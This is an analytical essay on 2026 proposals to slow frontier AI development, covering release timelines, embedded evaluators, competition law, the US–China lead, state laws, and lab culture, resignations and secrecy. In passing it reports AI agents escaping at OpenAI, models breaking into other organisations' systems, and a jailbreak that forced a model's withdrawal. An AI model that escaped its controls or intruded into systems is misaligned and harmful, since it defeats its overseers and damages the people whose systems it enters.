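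Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity, because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. It would therefore seem far from the limit. An inspector would easily notice this trick, but might need access to the training data and methods to detect subtler versions.

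A limit on perplexity also does not stop other kinds of progress. Developers could keep improving pretrained models with RL, perhaps enough to produce an AI that does research better than people. They could also find better pretraining methods and save them for later. If researchers found improvements worth seven ECI points during a six-month freeze, a company could make much of that gain soon after the freeze ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if an outside body enforces it, because safety researchers could use the time before the jump.

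A limit on perplexity would capture much of the improvement that comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on chips would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency. But Pachocki did not settle which milestone would lift the limit or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The proposal cannot delay any model until developers settle both questions.

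### Did anything slow down?

Companies kept releasing models after they endorsed pacing:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, first to selected customers |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI adds GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
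| 9 November | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the models still came out 56 days apart, which matches the company's average interval over the previous year. The next Astra model took 75 days, which is longer than average but shorter than two of the six earlier intervals. Without the pause, GPT-6 Astra might have come out even sooner, or the pause may mainly have affected models not yet released.

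Releases are a late indicator of how fast developers are training models. Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale ten days after Amodei's essay, so Anthropic must have trained it before the essay appeared. If developers slowed their training in autumn 2026, the effect on releases would only appear in 2027.

Evidence from inside the companies also shows no slowdown up to October. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining figures over the past year. Neither finding shows the effect of Anthropic's delay, which began in November.

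Even next year's scores may not show the delay's effect, because a loss of 1.6 ECI points is smaller than the uncertainty around a leading model's score. The real loss is probably even smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay and Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

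A delay of this length also offsets little of the recent speed-up. If a company advances twice as fast as before but loses six full weeks of the year, it still makes as much progress that year as it used to make in about 1.8 years.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run start, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentions a delay of more than a month, and companies can face legal action for false statements in such documents. The filing is good evidence of a delay, but outsiders cannot use it to check the exact dates or how much work continued.

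OpenAI's pause doesn't fit the simplest theory of a race, in which only a leader with time to spare can risk waiting, because OpenAI was slightly behind Anthropic on the ECI that August. An embarrassing failure in its own laboratory had given it more reason not to carry on as before. The timing suggests that a developer may respond more strongly to an incident than to its position in the race, although one case is weak evidence.

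### Evaluators with passes and no power to stop a launch

Embedded evaluators could check a claimed delay by reading training records and talking to the people who run the computers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees would get such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

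METR could not have estimated Anthropic's acceleration without this access. But Mowshowitz argues that the companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. The redactions in METR's report are one effect.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. METR can tell the public that a company broke a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run. A bad report could still hurt sales or alarm investors, but the company has the stronger position if its evaluators need its access more than it needs their goodwill.

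The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the article, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason to have evaluators publicly funded or appointed, but they don't show that METR has been lenient. Its reviewers publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and found a larger acceleration than the company had reported.

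### Competition law and the charge of forming a cartel

American companies that agreed to develop AI more slowly could violate the Sherman Act, the main federal law against anticompetitive agreements, which forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the outcome depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. Courts condemn a plain agreement to restrict output without asking whether it had benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

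Under competition law, an agreement among rivals to slow their progress looks like a restriction on output. Investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable would carry much less legal risk, but it might not slow anyone down. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. In his essay, Amodei therefore asks the government to mediate or waive the competition rules.

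In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio suspects a familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company adopts a burdensome practice and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative adds that only large, established companies could easily afford the new rules.

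These critics are right that Anthropic could gain, since a slowdown tends to preserve companies' relative positions and Anthropic is near the top. But the proposed limit on using new models for research would also slow Anthropic considerably, because its own AI now contributes so much to its progress. Amodei also wants the law to cover only frontier companies, so a small newcomer would be exempt until it caught up, although it might then find the last step harder.

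Competition law explains why the leading companies have not signed a joint timetable, but not why any one of them keeps its own fast schedule. A company may slow down or admit evaluators without an agreement with its rivals.

### Investors who accepted the warning

Anthropic needed investors' money while it was arguing for restraint. In the risk section of its prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It still raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

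The warning will make it harder for shareholders to complain if safety work slows the company, because they knew it might. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. But the company still has to pay for enormous orders of computing power, and Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement.

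Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, which suggests that investors did not regard it as a disaster. The rise doesn't prove that investors like caution, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy. Some investors may also have cared more about Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software, which pushed down the shares of several software firms.

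Postponing a training run may cost a company less than the length of the delay suggests, because when computing power is scarce, it can use the freed chips to serve more customers or run smaller experiments. A long delay would cost more, since customers would eventually leave for a better model. Karpf points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share listing.

### How much of its lead would America lose?

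Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might not be able to overtake them, because they would have less new work to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American work to learn from. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, and especially doubts that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it.

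Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and American developers stop for three months. If Chinese developers keep their current pace, the gap shrinks to four months. If half of that pace comes from copying, and the copying stops completely, they make only a month and a half of progress and the gap is still five and a half months. The true result probably lies between these figures, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already public.

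A delay may protect the lead if the company uses the time to improve security. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model could erase a seven-month lead at once. Six weeks of security work would, on average, save as much of the lead as it used up if it cut the chance of such a theft by about 20 percentage points, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it does.

This reasoning supports short delays much better than long ones. If a pause lasted longer than the lead, Chinese developers would catch up even if they were progressing more slowly. They could then keep up by developing their own methods, although with far fewer chips. Amodei wants any slowdown to come with tighter controls on chip sales to China. Those controls would make a longer delay less risky for the United States but might make China less willing to cooperate. The two governments have taken a smaller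 step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### What common rules change

A rule that applies to everyone removes much of the penalty for going slower, because the companies' positions stay roughly the same. The existing rules, however, mostly require companies to publish and report things:

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December |
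| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

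President Trump signed the accord with leading companies 17 days after Amodei's first essay, although he had rejected a slowdown. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the December deadline. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's own promises, but a company that breaks it faces no fine.

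The state laws are binding. New York's law covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which Anthropic earned every eight minutes in September 2026. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the fine. California can also fine a company that breaks its own published framework, which makes companies' promises more credible but gives them a reason to promise less.

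Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A yearly audit could reveal a dropped test or a false claim about safeguards, but it would often come too late to affect a particular launch, because a leading developer can release half a dozen models between audits.

None of these rules sets a maximum pace. Amodei asks Congress to set one in his second essay. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, and regulators to have the power to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. If a new model was much more capable than the last, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

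The length of the wait matters because it limits how fast AI can improve itself. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives people time to examine a model, but it would hardly slow rapid self-improvement, since it allows new generations much more often than developers now release them. A 60- or 90-day wait would slow it, provided that regulators could tell research on capability from research on safety. A better way of training a model to follow instructions, for example, may be both.

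Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds and leaves a qualified agency to set them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that the plan gives officials a switch to turn AI off without explaining who would control the officials, Freedom Bunker reported. Mowshowitz worries that an unwilling company could meet a requirement to assess risks with a document that reveals very little.

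Even without such a law, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June and demanded that the company fix a jailbreak before restoring access. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that such a fix was impossible, because a model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a model only through a clear procedure, so a developer would know before training what it had to prove.

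## How has the pace changed work and culture inside the labs?

Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026. By then its model Claude was writing over 90% of the code the company added to its systems. This was possible only because models had improved. Staff at the labs also describe long hours, sudden changes of priority, secrecy and protest. These are harder to attribute to the pace of progress, because the labs were also hiring very fast and making some of their employees rich.

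### Two code reds

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search engine, according to Goldman (2025). Google reportedly moved people from research and other departments to work on AI products. It announced a chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and in April 2023 merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind. Google was reacting to ChatGPT's popularity more than to a jump in capability, since OpenAI had released the first GPT-3.5 model eight months before ChatGPT.

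OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on the ECI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reports that he wrote to staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". The company ranks emergencies as yellow, orange or red, and had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

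Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted staff to make it faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. Gizmodo reported that some people would change teams temporarily. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* lists the delayed projects: advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

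GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and put OpenAI back in the lead. Altman had told staff in the same memo that a new reasoning model, due the following week, already beat Gemini 3, so the code red cannot have produced GPT-5.2. At most, the code red brought the launch forward and improved the product around the model.

The projects OpenAI delayed included major sources of revenue that it was counting on to break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). Altman evidently thought that losing users to Google would hurt OpenAI more than a late start in advertising. None of the delayed projects named in these reports was safety work. Most of the coverage relies on one memo, which is good evidence of what Altman asked for but weaker evidence of what his staff did.

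The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 slowed work down. The company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and teams had to rebuild their workflows under tighter rules. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model. OpenAI reports that chip use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

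### Growth, hours and pay

The software engineer Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for just over a year, during which it grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000. By the time he left, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. "Everything breaks when you scale that quickly," he wrote in an account published after his departure and relayed by Willison (2025) in *Reflections on OpenAI*. Briefly's *Reflections on OpenAI* lists communication, management and product delivery among the problems.

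French-Owen also described building Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks from the first line of code to launch. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends. He said that some teams sprinted while others kept a steadier pace, so his hours were not typical of everyone's. He had no grievance against the company and left because he wanted a fresh start. That makes his account of the disorder more credible, though he saw only part of a large organisation.

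Anthropic has grown even faster. At least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so many newcomers must have learned how the company works from people who were fairly new themselves. According to Basu's *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic*, the company told investors that it has a "low-ego" culture in which the best argument wins regardless of seniority. Because this description comes from a company offering shares, it is weak evidence of how employees treat one another.

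Some leaders have openly asked for long hours. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity, and that competition had accelerated immensely. His memo directly links long hours to competition, but it doesn't show how many hours staff worked. Nobody can say how much the working week has grown without figures for hours worked in 2022 and now.

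Developers also compete for the few people who have trained frontier models. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to exaggerate the offers, and Meta disputed his description, but Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer. Such sums make more sense given the companies' income. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so losing a key researcher could cost it far more than a large salary.

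Lab staff receive much of their pay in shares, which gives them a personal interest in growth. Anthropic's seven founders each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the public offering, worth about $250 million per founder at the assumed price of $74 a share. A delayed product could also make a large financial difference to an employee with far fewer shares. Shares can also encourage caution, since a serious accident would reduce their value.

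### From writing code to checking it

Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The company's prospectus didn't define a "contribution" or say how much of Claude's code people had to correct. The figures come from Anthropic's internal systems, and the company benefits from them as advertising for a coding product it sells.

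In June, Anthropic had put output per engineer at eight times the level of earlier years. If both figures measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold within a few months. Large teams of agents may explain part of that jump, but the two figures also use different baselines. Neither figure measures how good or concise the new code is.

OpenAI has published more detail about how its researchers work with agents. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. People still did nearly all the high-level planning. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would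 take a person four to eight hours.

Checking code is harder to speed up than writing it. If an engineer spent one hour a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much with the same care would take 45 hours a day. The engineer would have to read a smaller share of the code or use software to check it.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that output per engineer tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. The company now runs AI reviewers on nearly every proposed change, though a person must still approve each one. The share of changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, which suggests that people had been letting a lot through without much discussion. But Anthropic published these figures to promote the tool, and more comments do not necessarily mean more bugs found. A reviewer built from the same model that wrote the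 code may also miss the same mistakes.

### Skill, mentoring and pressure

Engineers practise some of their skills less when Claude does the work, but they need those skills to judge what it produces. Anthropic (2025) calls this the "paradox of supervision". The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented beginner, and said that only someone with experience would have noticed the problem. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

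Engineers disagreed about whether the loss of skill mattered. Some solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. Others thought they would never need the old skills again, or said that trying ideas faster had taught them more. A senior engineer worried more about beginners, who might accept Claude's answers without learning how to recognise a good one.

The survey is better evidence of what staff worry about than of how common those worries are. Staff volunteered, their answers were not anonymous, and they were describing models far weaker than those of late 2026. But the tension between getting more done and understanding the code isn't unique to Anthropic. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), a study of 76 developers doing programming tasks, also found it.

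Colleagues also ask one another for less help. About half of Anthropic's interviewees said they worked with their teams as before, but others took most of their questions to Claude. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but said they got better answers and learned faster. According to OpenAI's records, researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, fewer attend the sessions where teams help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions.

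Faster tools have not obviously made the work lighter. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. They used Claude in about 59% of their work, so this extra work made up roughly a sixth of everything they did. Much of it was useful, such as more experiments, better documentation and small repairs, but it took up some of the time they had saved.

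Agents may also add to the pressure because they work without breaks, and an engineer who stops to read one agent's result carefully can hold up several others. Agents have also become a large resource to manage. Since April 2026, Anthropic's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Running Claude costs the company less than those prices suggest, and it has kept hiring throughout.

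### What developers no longer publish

OpenAI's founders discussed secrecy long before the present race. In January 2016, weeks after the company's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to the others, in an email quoted by Willison, that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing would help with recruitment for a while. The reason he gave was that someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use published methods to build an unsafe AI.

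Labs later began to withhold research for commercial reasons also. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and computing power, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind, which had published more freely, reportedly began in 2025 to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that long, so by the time such a paper appears, its method may no longer give Google much of an advantage.

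Secrecy prevents outside scientists from repeating an experiment, finding mistakes in it or building on it. Rivals waste computing power on ideas that others have already found not to work. A developer may welcome that, since followers catch up partly by reading what the leader publishes. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for evidence of dangerous behaviour, which other companies need and which often reveals little about how to train a better model.

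The safety researcher Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in August 2026, thinks the public loses the most. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, and that voters will not support restraint while they cannot see the frontier. From OpenAI's figures on its agents and METR's report on Anthropic, outsiders have since learned more about the speed of research in these companies, but very little about the methods behind it.

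### Protest from inside

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish people who go public if those channels fail. OpenAI had said in May that it would release most former employees from such agreements.

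Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

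Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years "at the lab", but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how people inside the labs reason about the race than of any particular failure.

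He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, which makes a financial motive for the warning less likely. But he kept his OpenAI shares. He agreed that they were "blood money" when pressed about them at a Stanford event in November, and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

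Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he decided to leave on his own, then asked members of the AI safety community for advice, and that they quickly spread his message. Critics saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. The community's help explains part of his reach but doesn't affect whether he was right.

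Three days after Coxon resigned, Benton published his own reasons for leaving. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He gave no example of a test that Anthropic had dropped, but pointed to incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' systems. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Benton wanted companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report near-misses and submit to independent assessments. He was about to join METR, which carries out such assessments, so he also had a professional interest in what he recommended.

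### How the companies answered

Anthropic's managers largely agreed with their critics. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and had managed Benton, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, he published his essay on pacing, in which he promised to admit outside evaluators. METR's staff had been working inside Anthropic since August, so the company had begun to let outsiders in before either man went public.

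Altman said it was unacceptable to take "like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody" by the end of the decade, The Business Times reported. Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the developers, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible.

Coxon claimed that many executives voice these fears in private but choose their words carefully in public. Hubinger's frankness is a counterexample, but Anthropic's prospectus supports the claim. Mowshowitz found that it mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Lawyers and investors read a prospectus differently from how researchers read a colleague's post, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was lying.

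### The people who stay silent

It is almost impossible to estimate from two resignations at a company of 5,300 how many other employees share the same worries. If one in 1,000 worried employees resigns publicly, two resignations imply about 2,000 worried employees, or 38% of the staff. If one in 50 does, they imply 100, or 2%. Someone with savings, another job offer and a work permit that doesn't depend on the job can leave more easily than an equally worried colleague without these advantages.

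The staff who stay are also self-selected. People who fear the technology most may never apply, and departures over safety leave the remaining staff less worried on average. But some stay because they are worried. Hubinger judges the danger much as Coxon does but reached the opposite conclusion about where to work. The more than 1,200 people who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing are a broader group than those who resigned, but they also chose to speak. A repeated anonymous survey by an outside body, with a high response rate, would be much better evidence than any of these.

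### Pace, growth, money and leadership

The pace of progress explains the departures of Coxon and Benton better than it explains Leike's. When Leike resigned in May 2024, the ECI record had risen only slightly since GPT-4, more than a year earlier. He objected to OpenAI's priorities, which its leaders had chosen while capabilities were improving slowly. Coxon and Benton left when progress was much faster, and both objected specifically to AI that speeds up its own development.

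Leadership also makes a difference at any given pace. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Both companies faced the same rivals and had access to much the same technology, so if he is right, the difference came from whom they hired and what their leaders told them. Coxon is one witness, and he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

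The effects of growth and money are harder to separate from those of pace, because better models bring in the customers whose spending drives both. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Any company that grew so fast would have overworked managers, confused newcomers and employees with a lot to lose, even if its product never changed. A year in which models kept improving quickly while hiring and revenue levelled off would be a better test, but no leading developer has had one since ChatGPT came out.
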